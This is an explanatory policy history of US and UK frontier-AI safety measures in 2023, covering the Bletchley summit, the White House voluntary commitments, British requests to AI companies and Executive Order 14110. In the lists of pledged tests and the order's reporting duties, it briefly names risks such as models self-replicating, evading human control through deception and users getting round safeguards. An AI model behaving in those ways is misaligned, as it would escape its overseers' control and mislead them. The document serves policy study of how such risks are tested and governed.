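# The United States and the United Kingdom in late 2023: rivalry and coordination over leadership on frontier AI safety

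## Why both governments wanted to lead on AI safety in 2023

Between July and November 2023, the United States and the United Kingdom each took steps to lead on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The American government obtained voluntary pledges from fifteen companies, including promises of red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm). It then issued Executive Order 14110 and announced an AI safety institute, the US AISI, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and founded its own institute, the UK AISI. All of this except the company pledges became public within eight days.

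The two countries are close allies, but some people who watched those eight days thought Washington had upstaged London. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that officials on both sides described close cooperation.

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from October 2022, was the central figure on the British side. Michelle Donelan was his Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, took charge of the government's AI taskforce. Matt Clifford, another entrepreneur, helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023 and later led the negotiations at the summit, according to TIME. The American side included President Joe Biden, Vice President Kamala Harris, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw AI policy at the White House.

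The summit's subject was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe how the term gained currency in 2023. It came with an argument about regulation. The most capable models need enormous computing power, and the amount was growing about fourfold each year, so only a few companies could build them. A government worried about severe harms, such as help with cyber or biological attacks, could therefore confine its rules to a handful of models and leave most AI companies alone. Critics replied that this would concentrate power and direct attention to speculative dangers. (Anderljung was himself the lead author of a 2023 paper that made the case for frontier regulation, so the history comes partly from a participant.)

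### The British bid

Sunak's government did not start from safety. It started from growth. Productivity was weak, inflation was high, and ministers hoped that technology policy could deliver some visible benefit from leaving the European Union. In March 2023 Donelan presented a white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), with the stated aim of making the country an "AI superpower". Its main choices were these:

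- Ministers would introduce no new legislation at first. They might later place a duty on regulators to take account of the new principles, and might drop even that if the voluntary arrangement worked.
- Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; contestability and redress.
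- There would be no new AI regulator.
- The rules would address the uses of AI and not the technology itself.

The accompanying UK government press release, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation". Ritchie and colleagues note that ministers judged it too early to take any specific regulatory action on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

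The same spring, the British government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, to be run like its COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. The original purpose was mostly industrial. Ministers wanted the country to develop "sovereign capabilities" in large models and to adopt the models broadly, provided that both were done safely and reliably.

The emphasis shifted in May. On the 24th, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, together with Chloe Smith, who was covering Donelan's maternity leave. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", and described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion of safeguards. Sunak had not dropped the commercial agenda. Two days later he met Sundar Pichai, the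 head of Google's parent company, and the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records that they discussed opportunities for growth. On 30 May, the heads of the same three laboratories joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

The origin of the idea for a summit is less certain. A House of Lords committee had proposed one in 2018, to be held in London by the end of 2019, but on the ethics of AI rather than catastrophe. Ritchie and colleagues, relying on later press reporting, write that the three chief executives argued in May that Britain could lead an international summit. The joint statement of 24 May refers only to possible avenues for international collaboration. If the press reports are right, the companies to be discussed at the summit helped suggest it, which would help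 explain why the idea appealed to a government that had just declined to regulate them.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day before his meeting with Biden. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave several reasons for Britain to host: it ranked third in AI behind the United States and China, its AI sector employed 50,000 people, OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices in London, and it could act faster outside the EU. The release also cited the previous week's extinction warning, which would have seemed inconsistent with the white paper in March.

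Five days later, in his best-known statement of the ambition, Sunak told London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation" (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). He also said that the £100 million for the taskforce meant Britain was putting more money into AI safety than any other government. Ministers had first announced that money for national capability and adoption, but the taskforce's work did shift towards safety. The government put Hogarth, who had publicly warned against a race towards human-level AI, in charge of it and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

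Britain offered to be the place where countries agreed rules on AI, but it had no rules of its own for frontier AI. ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that Sunak hoped for a global regulator based in Britain, along with a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Ten weeks earlier, he had ruled out creating any AI regulator at home. LBC's *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks* (2023) reported that, speaking to broadcasters in Washington, he cited Britain's ability "to put regulation in place" quickly as a reason to let it lead.

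### What Biden promised in June

Sunak sought and won American backing in Washington. At the joint press conference on 8 June, Biden said "we're looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall", according to the rush transcript in CNN's *Biden & British PM Hold Joint News Conference* (2023). He described the effort as assembling a group of nations and a proposal. He added that the United States trusted no country's ability to negotiate the matter more than Britain's, and that the two governments were "in lockstep".

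Biden's generous words were off the cuff, and a few sentences later he said "help lead" rather than "lead". The written commitment in that day's joint statement, *The Atlantic Declaration* (White House, 2023), was narrower. The United States welcomed the summit and committed itself "to attend at a high level". The two governments said they would accelerate their cooperation on AI, with a focus on safe and responsible development. They also agreed that senior officials from the White House and Downing Street would meet twice a year to follow up the whole declaration, which gave them a regular channel they could also use for AI.

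The June declaration states that the United States "is undertaking a process to advance a comprehensive approach" to AI risk and opportunity, including engagement with companies, civil society and allies. British officials could tell from this that American measures were on the way, but not what they would be or when they would arrive. The declaration contains no American promise to wait for the summit before acting, or to adopt whatever came out of it. The same paragraph describes the summit as an effort on "safety and security at the frontier", so both governments endorsed a text that gave the British project a narrower subject than the American one.

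In November, Bloomberg cited Sunak's earlier request for Biden's backing as an illustration of Britain's status as a junior partner. That seems a fair description of the relationship, but the request is weaker as evidence of rivalry, since any host of a summit on frontier AI would have needed the United States, where most frontier AI is built.

### The American starting point

In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The first two are American companies, and DeepMind, though founded in London, has belonged to Google since 2014. An American president could summon all three as head of their own government. Sunak acknowledged this at the press conference, where he remarked that Biden had recently convened the companies and that Downing Street had done the same. Ritchie and colleagues write that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, the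 EU's market power and China's economic weight.

The imbalance between the two countries was greatest in money and much smaller in research output. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, an annual statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put private investment in AI in 2022 at $47.4 billion in the United States, $13.4 billion in China and $4.4 billion in the United Kingdom.

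| Stanford HAI's measure | United States | United Kingdom | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2022 | $47.4 billion | $4.4 billion | 11 to 1 |
| Private AI investment, 2013 to 2022 | $248.9 billion | $18.2 billion | 14 to 1 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2022 | 542 | 99 | 5.5 to 1 |
| Significant machine-learning systems, 2022 | 16 | 8 | 2 to 1 |
| Authors of those systems, 2022 | 285 | 139 | 2 to 1 |

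Both figures probably overstate Britain's position relative to the United States. The investment count covers only start-ups that had raised more than $1.5 million, so it excludes what Google or Microsoft spent internally on their own models. Stanford HAI assigned researchers to countries by the headquarters of their institution and credited a system to every country with at least one contributing author, so DeepMind's work would presumably count as British even though an American company owned it. Still, the figures partly explain the form of the British bid. With a tenth of the capital and half as many notable systems, Britain had little chance of out-building the United States, but it had people who could test models, and a government doesn't need an AI industry to convene a meeting.

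Earlier American policy had focused partly on national security and competition with China, which led to export controls on the most advanced chips in October 2022. It had also focused on civil rights. In the same month, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The Blueprint addressed harms that people were already suffering, typically from automated decisions about hiring, credit, housing or medical care.

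The Blueprint resembles the British white paper of March 2023. Both include principles on safety, fairness or discrimination, explanation, and redress or recourse to a person, and neither was binding. In early spring 2023, the two governments broadly agreed on what AI policy was about. They diverged when Sunak turned to extreme risks in May and June, while the Biden administration continued its civil rights work and added frontier risks to it.

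Congress also constrained Biden. Republicans held the House of Representatives and Democrats the Senate, and in October 2023 the House spent three weeks without a Speaker. Stanford HAI counted nine AI-related bills that became law in the United States in 2022, compared with two in the United Kingdom and more than in any other country it compared. None of the nine set general rules for developers of powerful models, and Congress passed no such law in 2023. This left Biden with the tools a president can use alone, chiefly persuasion and orders to federal agencies. Sunak had a parliamentary majority that could have passed an AI law, but he chose not to seek one.

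Both governments had reasons to want a visible role in AI safety, but each lacked something it needed to lead. Sunak had a date and venue for a summit and the attention of the AI laboratories, but most of them were outside UK jurisdiction. Those laboratories were under US jurisdiction, but Biden had no AI safety statute to apply to them.

### Leadership and framing

Governments can compete over AI safety in two ways that are easy to run together.

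The first reason is competition for leadership, which can mean being seen as first, hosting the meetings, or setting rules that others follow. The same country does not always achieve all three. In June 2023, Britain was trying hard to be seen as first and to host the meetings. It was badly placed to set the rules because it preferred not to legislate, and governments with that preference rarely write rules that others copy. Some forms of leadership cannot be shared. There can be only one first global summit on AI safety, and only one government can truthfully claim to have set up the world's first AI safety institute.

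The second is competition over framing, or which risks count as AI safety. If the term covers only the danger that a future model helps someone build a weapon or escapes human control, the natural measures are tests of a few frontier models, and the natural participants are the laboratories, security officials and technical researchers. If it also covers a biased hiring tool or a faked intimate image, the measures include civil rights enforcement and consumer protection, and many more people have a claim to take part. The definition also affects where money and staff go.

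A government could go first by hosting the summit but have a guest redefine the subject, or it could have its definition adopted in a document remembered as another country's achievement. Hosting also helps a government frame the subject, because the host writes the first draft of the agenda. The name "AI Safety Summit" and the theme of frontier AI were already choices about framing. The two governments could compromise on framing by widening the definition to cover both sets of risks, but they could not both be first.

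### Four signs of rivalry or coordination

Governments rarely announce that they are competing with an ally, so whether the United States and the United Kingdom were competing has to be judged from their actions. Four signs help, but each has a weakness.

1. Did one government tell the other beforehand? A surprise points to rivalry and early notice to coordination. But notice is not consent, and most of the evidence for it comes from officials who had every reason to deny a quarrel.
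2. Did the measures fit together? Two institutes that share out tests are coordinating, while two that each ask the same company for the same access may not be. A good fit can also arise by accident, when both governments listen to the same few experts.
3. Who claimed to lead? Claims of being first or best are easy to find and easy to date. They are also cheap, and ministers often make them for voters at home with no thought of the ally.
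4. Did one side's move cost the other attention or influence? This comes closest to what people mean by upstaging. The difficulty is intent, because a large country's announcement can drown out a small one's without anybody having planned it.

June 1923 would be no help here, but June 2023 makes a reasonable trial run.

The joint statement of 8 June welcomes a summit that Sunak had announced only the day before, so American officials almost certainly knew of the plan while negotiating the text. On paper, the summit was compatible with Washington's own process. Sunak claimed leadership for Britain, and Biden repeated the claim. Neither side visibly lost anything. All four signs suggest coordination in June, but it had not yet been tested, because the United States had not announced a measure of its own that could compete with the summit for attention.

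The two governments' later conduct may show both rivalry and coordination. Allies share an interest in preventing powerful models from causing disasters, but they compete over credit, investment and whose approach becomes the standard. Officials may exchange drafts and agree on dates while their political leaders each seek the publicity. At the June press conference, Sunak said that Biden did "not believe in zero-sum competition amongst allies", a remark about trade recorded by CNN. Five months later, Raimondo told the summit that countries must find global solutions together but that "we will compete as nations", as Bloomberg reported. Both statements can be true at the same time, so each measure needs checking against each sign separately, without a single verdict on the whole period.

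### Timeline, June to 2 November 2023

In June, Sunak had promised only that a summit would take place in the autumn. On 24 August, the UK government's *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023) announced the month, so American officials knew from then on when the world's attention would be on Bletchley Park. The summit's main text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), gives the dates of the meeting. The order of events is weak evidence of motive, though, because an executive order takes months to prepare. Its signing date shows when a president chose to publish it, but not when or why his staff began writing it.

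| Date | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety for the autumn |
| 8 June | Biden backs the summit and commits the United States to attend at a high level | Sunak meets Biden at the White House; the two issue the Atlantic Declaration |
| 12 June | | Sunak calls for Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | |
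| 24 August | | The government sets the summit for November |
| 12 September | Eight more companies join the voluntary commitments | |
| 26 October | | Sunak announces the UK AISI |
| 30 October | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | |
| 1 November | Harris speaks in London; Raimondo announces the US AISI at Bletchley Park | The summit opens; 28 countries and the EU endorse the Bletchley Declaration |
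| 2 November | Harris attends the summit | The summit closes; Sunak launches the UK AISI |

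## The White House voluntary commitments and Britain's requests to the same companies

Both governments met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. In his London Tech Week speech on 12 June, Sunak said that three of those companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The access would help researchers build better evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it might cause harm. The voluntary commitments to the White House followed more than five weeks later.

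Sunak gave no terms for the access. Early access suggests testing before release, while priority access could mean little more than being served before other customers once a model is on sale. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported a week later that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. The summit produced a testing agreement on 2 November, but access remained voluntary, and years later eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that British testers had not received a model before its release.

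The June promise was vague, but it concerned the models themselves. None of the pledges the companies made in Washington in July gave any government a right to test a model.

### The eight pledges of July

On 21 July, Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) under the headings of safety, security and trust.

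Safety:

- Red-teaming. The companies would test major new models themselves and bring in independent experts. They would pay particular attention to help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias.
- Information sharing. They would set up or join a forum to develop common standards and exchange information about emerging risks and attempts to get round safeguards. They would also "engage closely" with governments.

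Security:

- Model weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies would restrict access to unreleased weights to staff who needed it, store them securely and watch for insider threats.
- Outside reports of flaws. They would offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who found weaknesses.

Trust:

- Labelling. They would develop watermarks or other records of origin for AI-generated audio and images, and tools to check whether their own systems had made a given item. Text was not included.
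- Public reports. For each significant new release, they would publish the safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.
- Research on societal risks. This covered discrimination and privacy, together with a general promise to empower trust and safety teams and protect children.
- Public benefit. They would support AI systems that address problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens understand the technology.

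Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. An auditor could check who has access to a file of model weights, but a company could probably meet a commitment to "support" cancer research by doing very little.

The red-teaming pledge listed bias and discrimination alongside self-replicating models, more than three months before Harris argued for a broad definition of AI safety in London in November. The administration therefore did not invent her position that week to unsettle the summit.

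### Scope and enforcement

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. So the red-teaming and reporting pledges did not cover any model already on the market when the companies made them, or any new model weaker than GPT-4.

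There was no penalty for breaking a pledge. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023), noted that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation, told the AP that many technology companies had failed to live up to voluntary pledges. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The commission would have had to bring a case, and vague promises make such cases difficult.

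The White House didn't pretend otherwise. It called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. (Executive Order 14110 later made some reporting to the government compulsory.)

### Eight more companies in September

On 12 September, Raimondo and Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, announced a second group of signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

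The eight pledges stayed the same, but their scope changed. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied the model-specific promises to anything more powerful than the best model the signatory itself had produced. This made sense for the new group because Adobe or Salesforce might never build a model stronger than GPT-4, in which case they would have had almost no obligations under the July wording. Under the revised text, companies also had to consider each listed danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and could share information only as far as privacy law and their contracts allowed.

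On both occasions, the administration announced that it was developing an executive order. It gave no date and few details, but the July announcement was public and came more than three months before Biden signed the order. It is therefore hard to call the order itself a surprise to British officials, even if its timing was.

### The twenty governments

AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an unofficial copy of the White House fact sheet on the July pledges, lists twenty governments that the White House said it had already consulted on them. Five were European (Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands), four were from the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico), and seven were from Asia and the Pacific (Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea). The other four were Israel, the United Arab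 Emirates, Kenya and Nigeria. The list did not include China or the European Union as a body, though EU lawmakers were negotiating binding rules at the time.

The administration added that it wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI, Britain's hosting of a summit on AI safety, and India's chairing of the Global Partnership on AI.

This sentence shows that American officials had the summit in mind in July and wanted to be seen as supporting it, but it doesn't show that Britain influenced the pledges. "Consulted" could mean anything from weeks of exchanging drafts to a courtesy call the day before, and the White House named no dates and no change that any government had requested. Britain was also one of twenty governments listed, so the list is poor evidence of a special arrangement between the two allies.

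The sentence is also weak evidence of the administration's intentions, weaker than leaving Britain out would have been. An administration that meant to overshadow the summit would have used the same polite words to avoid snubbing an ally in a press release.

Small differences in the White House's wording are weak evidence about Anglo-American relations. The White House first described the Hiroshima Process as a critical forum for developing shared principles, but credited Britain only with hosting a summit. Perhaps Washington preferred to write international rules in the G7, to which both the United States and Britain belong. In September, officials shortened the sentence to say that the commitments "complement" the three projects. They still credited Japan and India with "leadership", but mentioned only the summit for Britain. They were probably just trimming the paragraph.

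### What Britain asked for

The British government opened formal talks with other countries and frontier AI companies on 4 September and published five objectives for the summit, according to a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). One objective was to identify measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. Later that month, Donelan asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Anthropic also sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October, according to its introduction to them, *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*.

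The policies appeared on 27 October, five days before the summit. On the same day, the UK government published a long paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), to help readers judge them.

The UK government's page of company policies has seven entries, one for each company that signed the White House commitments in July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, listed only six and omitted Inflection, whose policy presumably arrived late. The page has no entry for any of the companies that signed in September, although one of them, Stability AI, had its headquarters in London.

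The headings overlap almost as neatly as the names:

| White House pledge, July 2023 | British heading, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Internal and external red-teaming | Model evaluations and red teaming |
| Information sharing | Model reporting and information sharing |
| Public reports on models | Model reporting and information sharing |
| Protecting model weights | Security controls including securing model weights |
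| Outside reports of flaws | Reporting structure for vulnerabilities |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | Identifiers of AI-generated material |
| Research on societal risks | Prioritising research on risks posed by AI |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | None |
| None | Responsible capability scaling |
| None | Preventing and monitoring model misuse |
| None | Data input controls and audits |

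British officials acknowledged the overlap. They described six of their paper's nine headings as measures that "many leading companies committed to in July 2023", and kept them in the same order as the American list. In that passage they credited the companies without mentioning the White House. They called their paper the world's first overview of emerging safety processes for frontier AI, a claim that is easier to defend for the whole paper than for those six headings.

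The White House had asked companies for research on "societal risks", with bias, discrimination and privacy as its examples. Britain dropped the word "societal" and asked for research on "risks". The change fitted a summit about frontier dangers, but it was a change of emphasis, since the British paper elsewhere asks companies to test their models for bias and discrimination.

Britain asked for considerably more than the July pledges in other areas, including responsible capability scaling. Under this approach, a company assesses a model's risks before training, sets thresholds for how dangerous the model may become before extra precautions are required, and commits to specific safeguards at each threshold. It also prepares to pause if the model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The July pledges included no conditions under which a company would stop.

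The British paper also suggested that companies tell the relevant government authorities about a large model before training it, including how much computing power they planned to use and why they considered the risk acceptable. They would update the authorities during training and report security and safety incidents, including near misses. The July pledge on information sharing, by contrast, was mostly about a forum for companies. The British paper's sections on misuse and data covered monitoring what customers do with a model and removing training material likely to give it dangerous abilities.

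The British government offered its paper as advice, writing that it should not be read as policy that companies had to carry out and describing it as a "potential menu" for a very small number of them. Its list was longer and more demanding than the soft commitments the Americans had obtained, but no company had committed to it. Britain also had a set of company documents that outsiders could compare with the list.

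Britain kept the American list and added to it, which is better evidence of coordination than the sentence about supporting the summit. A government trying to displace an ally's standard would have had little reason to organise its own around it. But the July text was public, so British officials could have built on it without speaking to anyone in Washington.

### External red-teaming, from pledge to policy

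In July, the seven companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming and to "drawing on independent domain experts". The White House did not specify who counted as independent, how long the experts would have, what they could see, or whether a bad result would delay a release.

Britain answered several of those questions in October. It suggested that companies should:

- choose evaluators with relevant expertise and as few conflicts of interest as possible, and let them work before deployment in particular;
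- allow them enough time, and more of it as models became riskier or harder to assess;
- let them fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, because anyone who obtained the weights could do the same;
- provide a version without the safety features, so that they could see what a user who defeated those features would get;
- let them discuss their findings, except where publication would cause harm or expose commercial secrets.

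Anthropic's reply to the British government, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, directly links the two governments' requests. The company said it had supported including red-teaming in the July commitments and was pleased that more companies had since joined. It said it had invested significantly in red-teaming its own models and had released data from this work, which other developers had downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. It also warned that robust evaluations were very hard to build.

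Investment and published data are relevant things to tell a government about, but neither lets an outsider test an unreleased model. On a later page, *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic says it uses both internal and external red-teaming to look for problems such as deception. It introduces the list of methods with the words "we may employ". After at least three documents and requests from two governments, Anthropic had affirmed the practice, but the wording still let the company decide when to apply it.

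### How the companies scored

A group of 15 outside researchers soon scored six companies' policies against the practices the British government had published ahead of the summit. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, counted 42 separate practices under the government's nine headings. The researchers gave each company two points for every practice its policy met, one for a possible match and none for a failure. Only Anthropic had published a capability scaling policy. No company invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none did particularly well on sharing information with governments. The reviewers concluded that regulation was necessary. They treated the list as "best practice", a stricter reading than the government's own description of it as a menu.

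Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, was harsher. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he called most of the British requests fine but complained that independent risk assessments were missing. He thought none of the companies' policies was close to adequate, although some were much better than others.

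Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later examined the White House pledges in full in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the wording of the eight pledges to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored 16 companies, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024, and counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

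The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. For the six companies in both studies, the results were as follows:

| Company | Summit policy against British practices (Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues) | Public record against White House pledges (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80% |
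| Google DeepMind / Google | 75% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% |
| Amazon | 58% | 67% |
| Meta | 48% | 67% |

The percentages in the two columns are not directly comparable, because one column is based on a single policy document and the other on a longer public record. Still, the same four companies lead in both, and Amazon and Meta trail.

The companies did worst on the pledge to protect model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this pledge as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower number fits the company scores they report. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated material, is inflated because firms that made no audio or image models automatically received full marks. On red-teaming, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of covering every risk area named in the pledge.

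A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, though the company may have acted without disclosing it. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they protect their model weights, and apart from the pledge on public reports, they had not promised to publish evidence of compliance. The study also can't show whether the pledges changed any company's behaviour, since a careful company might have done the same without them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor them or inform the public about progress.

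The scoring was strict on information sharing with governments. Procurement, congressional testimony and membership of a government consortium did not count. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, by signing agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The institute did not yet exist when the companies made their pledges in 2023.

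## Executive Order 14110 and the British choice not to legislate

Under the July pledges, companies were free to withhold information that the American government asked for. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, legally required them to provide some of it. Four days earlier, Sunak had said at the Royal Society in London that Britain was in no hurry to impose a similar requirement.

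### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to tell departments to write guidance, draft regulations, hire staff or use powers that Congress has already granted. He cannot use it to amend a statute or spend money that Congress has not provided, and his successor can cancel it with a signature.

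Most orders end with a paragraph acknowledging these limits. For example, the closing provisions of President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), require agencies to act within existing law and available funds, and give nobody a right to sue the government over the order. In September 2026, Trump instructed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that this order changed no statute, since only Congress can alter the statutory definition, and placed no obligation on private parties.

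An executive order can bind a private company only through a law that lets the executive make demands of it. Biden's order also excluded independent regulators from its definition of "agency", so he could only encourage bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission to act.

### The Defense Production Act and the duty to report

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies. In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden used the Act to direct the Commerce Secretary to impose reporting duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models" and owners of very large computing clusters. The Secretary had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to do so.

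A dual-use foundation model, as the order defined it, is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
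- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, for use in powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception.

A model still counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. The two governments feared much the same things about frontier AI itself, and the three examples would have fit in a British paper for the Bletchley summit.

Developers had to keep the government informed about:

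- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-teaming under guidance that NIST was to write, and what they had done in response.

Until NIST finished its guidance, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

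These duties only required companies to disclose information. In the interim period, a company that had never tested its model for self-replication had no results to send, and the reporting section did not require it to run the test. The section also did not let the government delay or forbid a release. The duties still went well beyond the July pledges. Wang and colleagues found that most companies published nothing about how they protected their model weights, but under the order they would have had to describe those protections to officials in private.

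Biden used a different law, on economic emergencies, to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring those companies to report any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. This part of the order contains no general exemption for allies. If the rules had taken effect, the US government could have learned of a British firm's training run on American machines, while the British government had no legal right to be told about it.

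### NIST's 270 days

The order gave NIST no power to regulate anyone. It gave the agency a list of technical work to finish within 270 days, by 26 July 2024:

- a companion for generative AI to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its existing guide to handling AI risks;
- a companion to its framework for secure software development, covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models;
- an initiative to create benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
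- guidelines for red-teaming, along with help in making test environments available to developers.

The red-teaming guidelines mattered most. They were advisory, but developers would have to report the results of tests based on them, so NIST's technical choices would have shaped a compulsory report. The Department of Energy had the same 270 days to develop a plan for tools that test whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

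### Comparing a training run with the threshold

Before training a model, a company cannot know for certain what the model will be able to do. The order therefore added an interim test that a company could apply in advance, based on the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The Commerce Secretary could replace the test's thresholds and had to keep them up to date.

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
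|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in one data centre with networking above 100 gigabits per second |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

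For a language model, engineers commonly estimate the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words in the training data. Meta disclosed both figures for the largest version of Llama 2, released in July 2023: 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

The compute used to train Llama 2 was less than 1% of the order's general threshold. It was more than eight times the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but that threshold did not apply because Meta trained Llama 2 mainly on ordinary text.

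Where a company keeps its model's size secret, the hardware offers another route. Take an imaginary company with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips never work at full speed throughout a run, so assume 40%. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

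The company would be below the threshold, but would cross it on about the 145th day if the run continued. Its cluster would not be reportable, because the order counted theoretical capacity, and 20,000 of these chips reach only a fifth of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that level would take about 100,000 chips.

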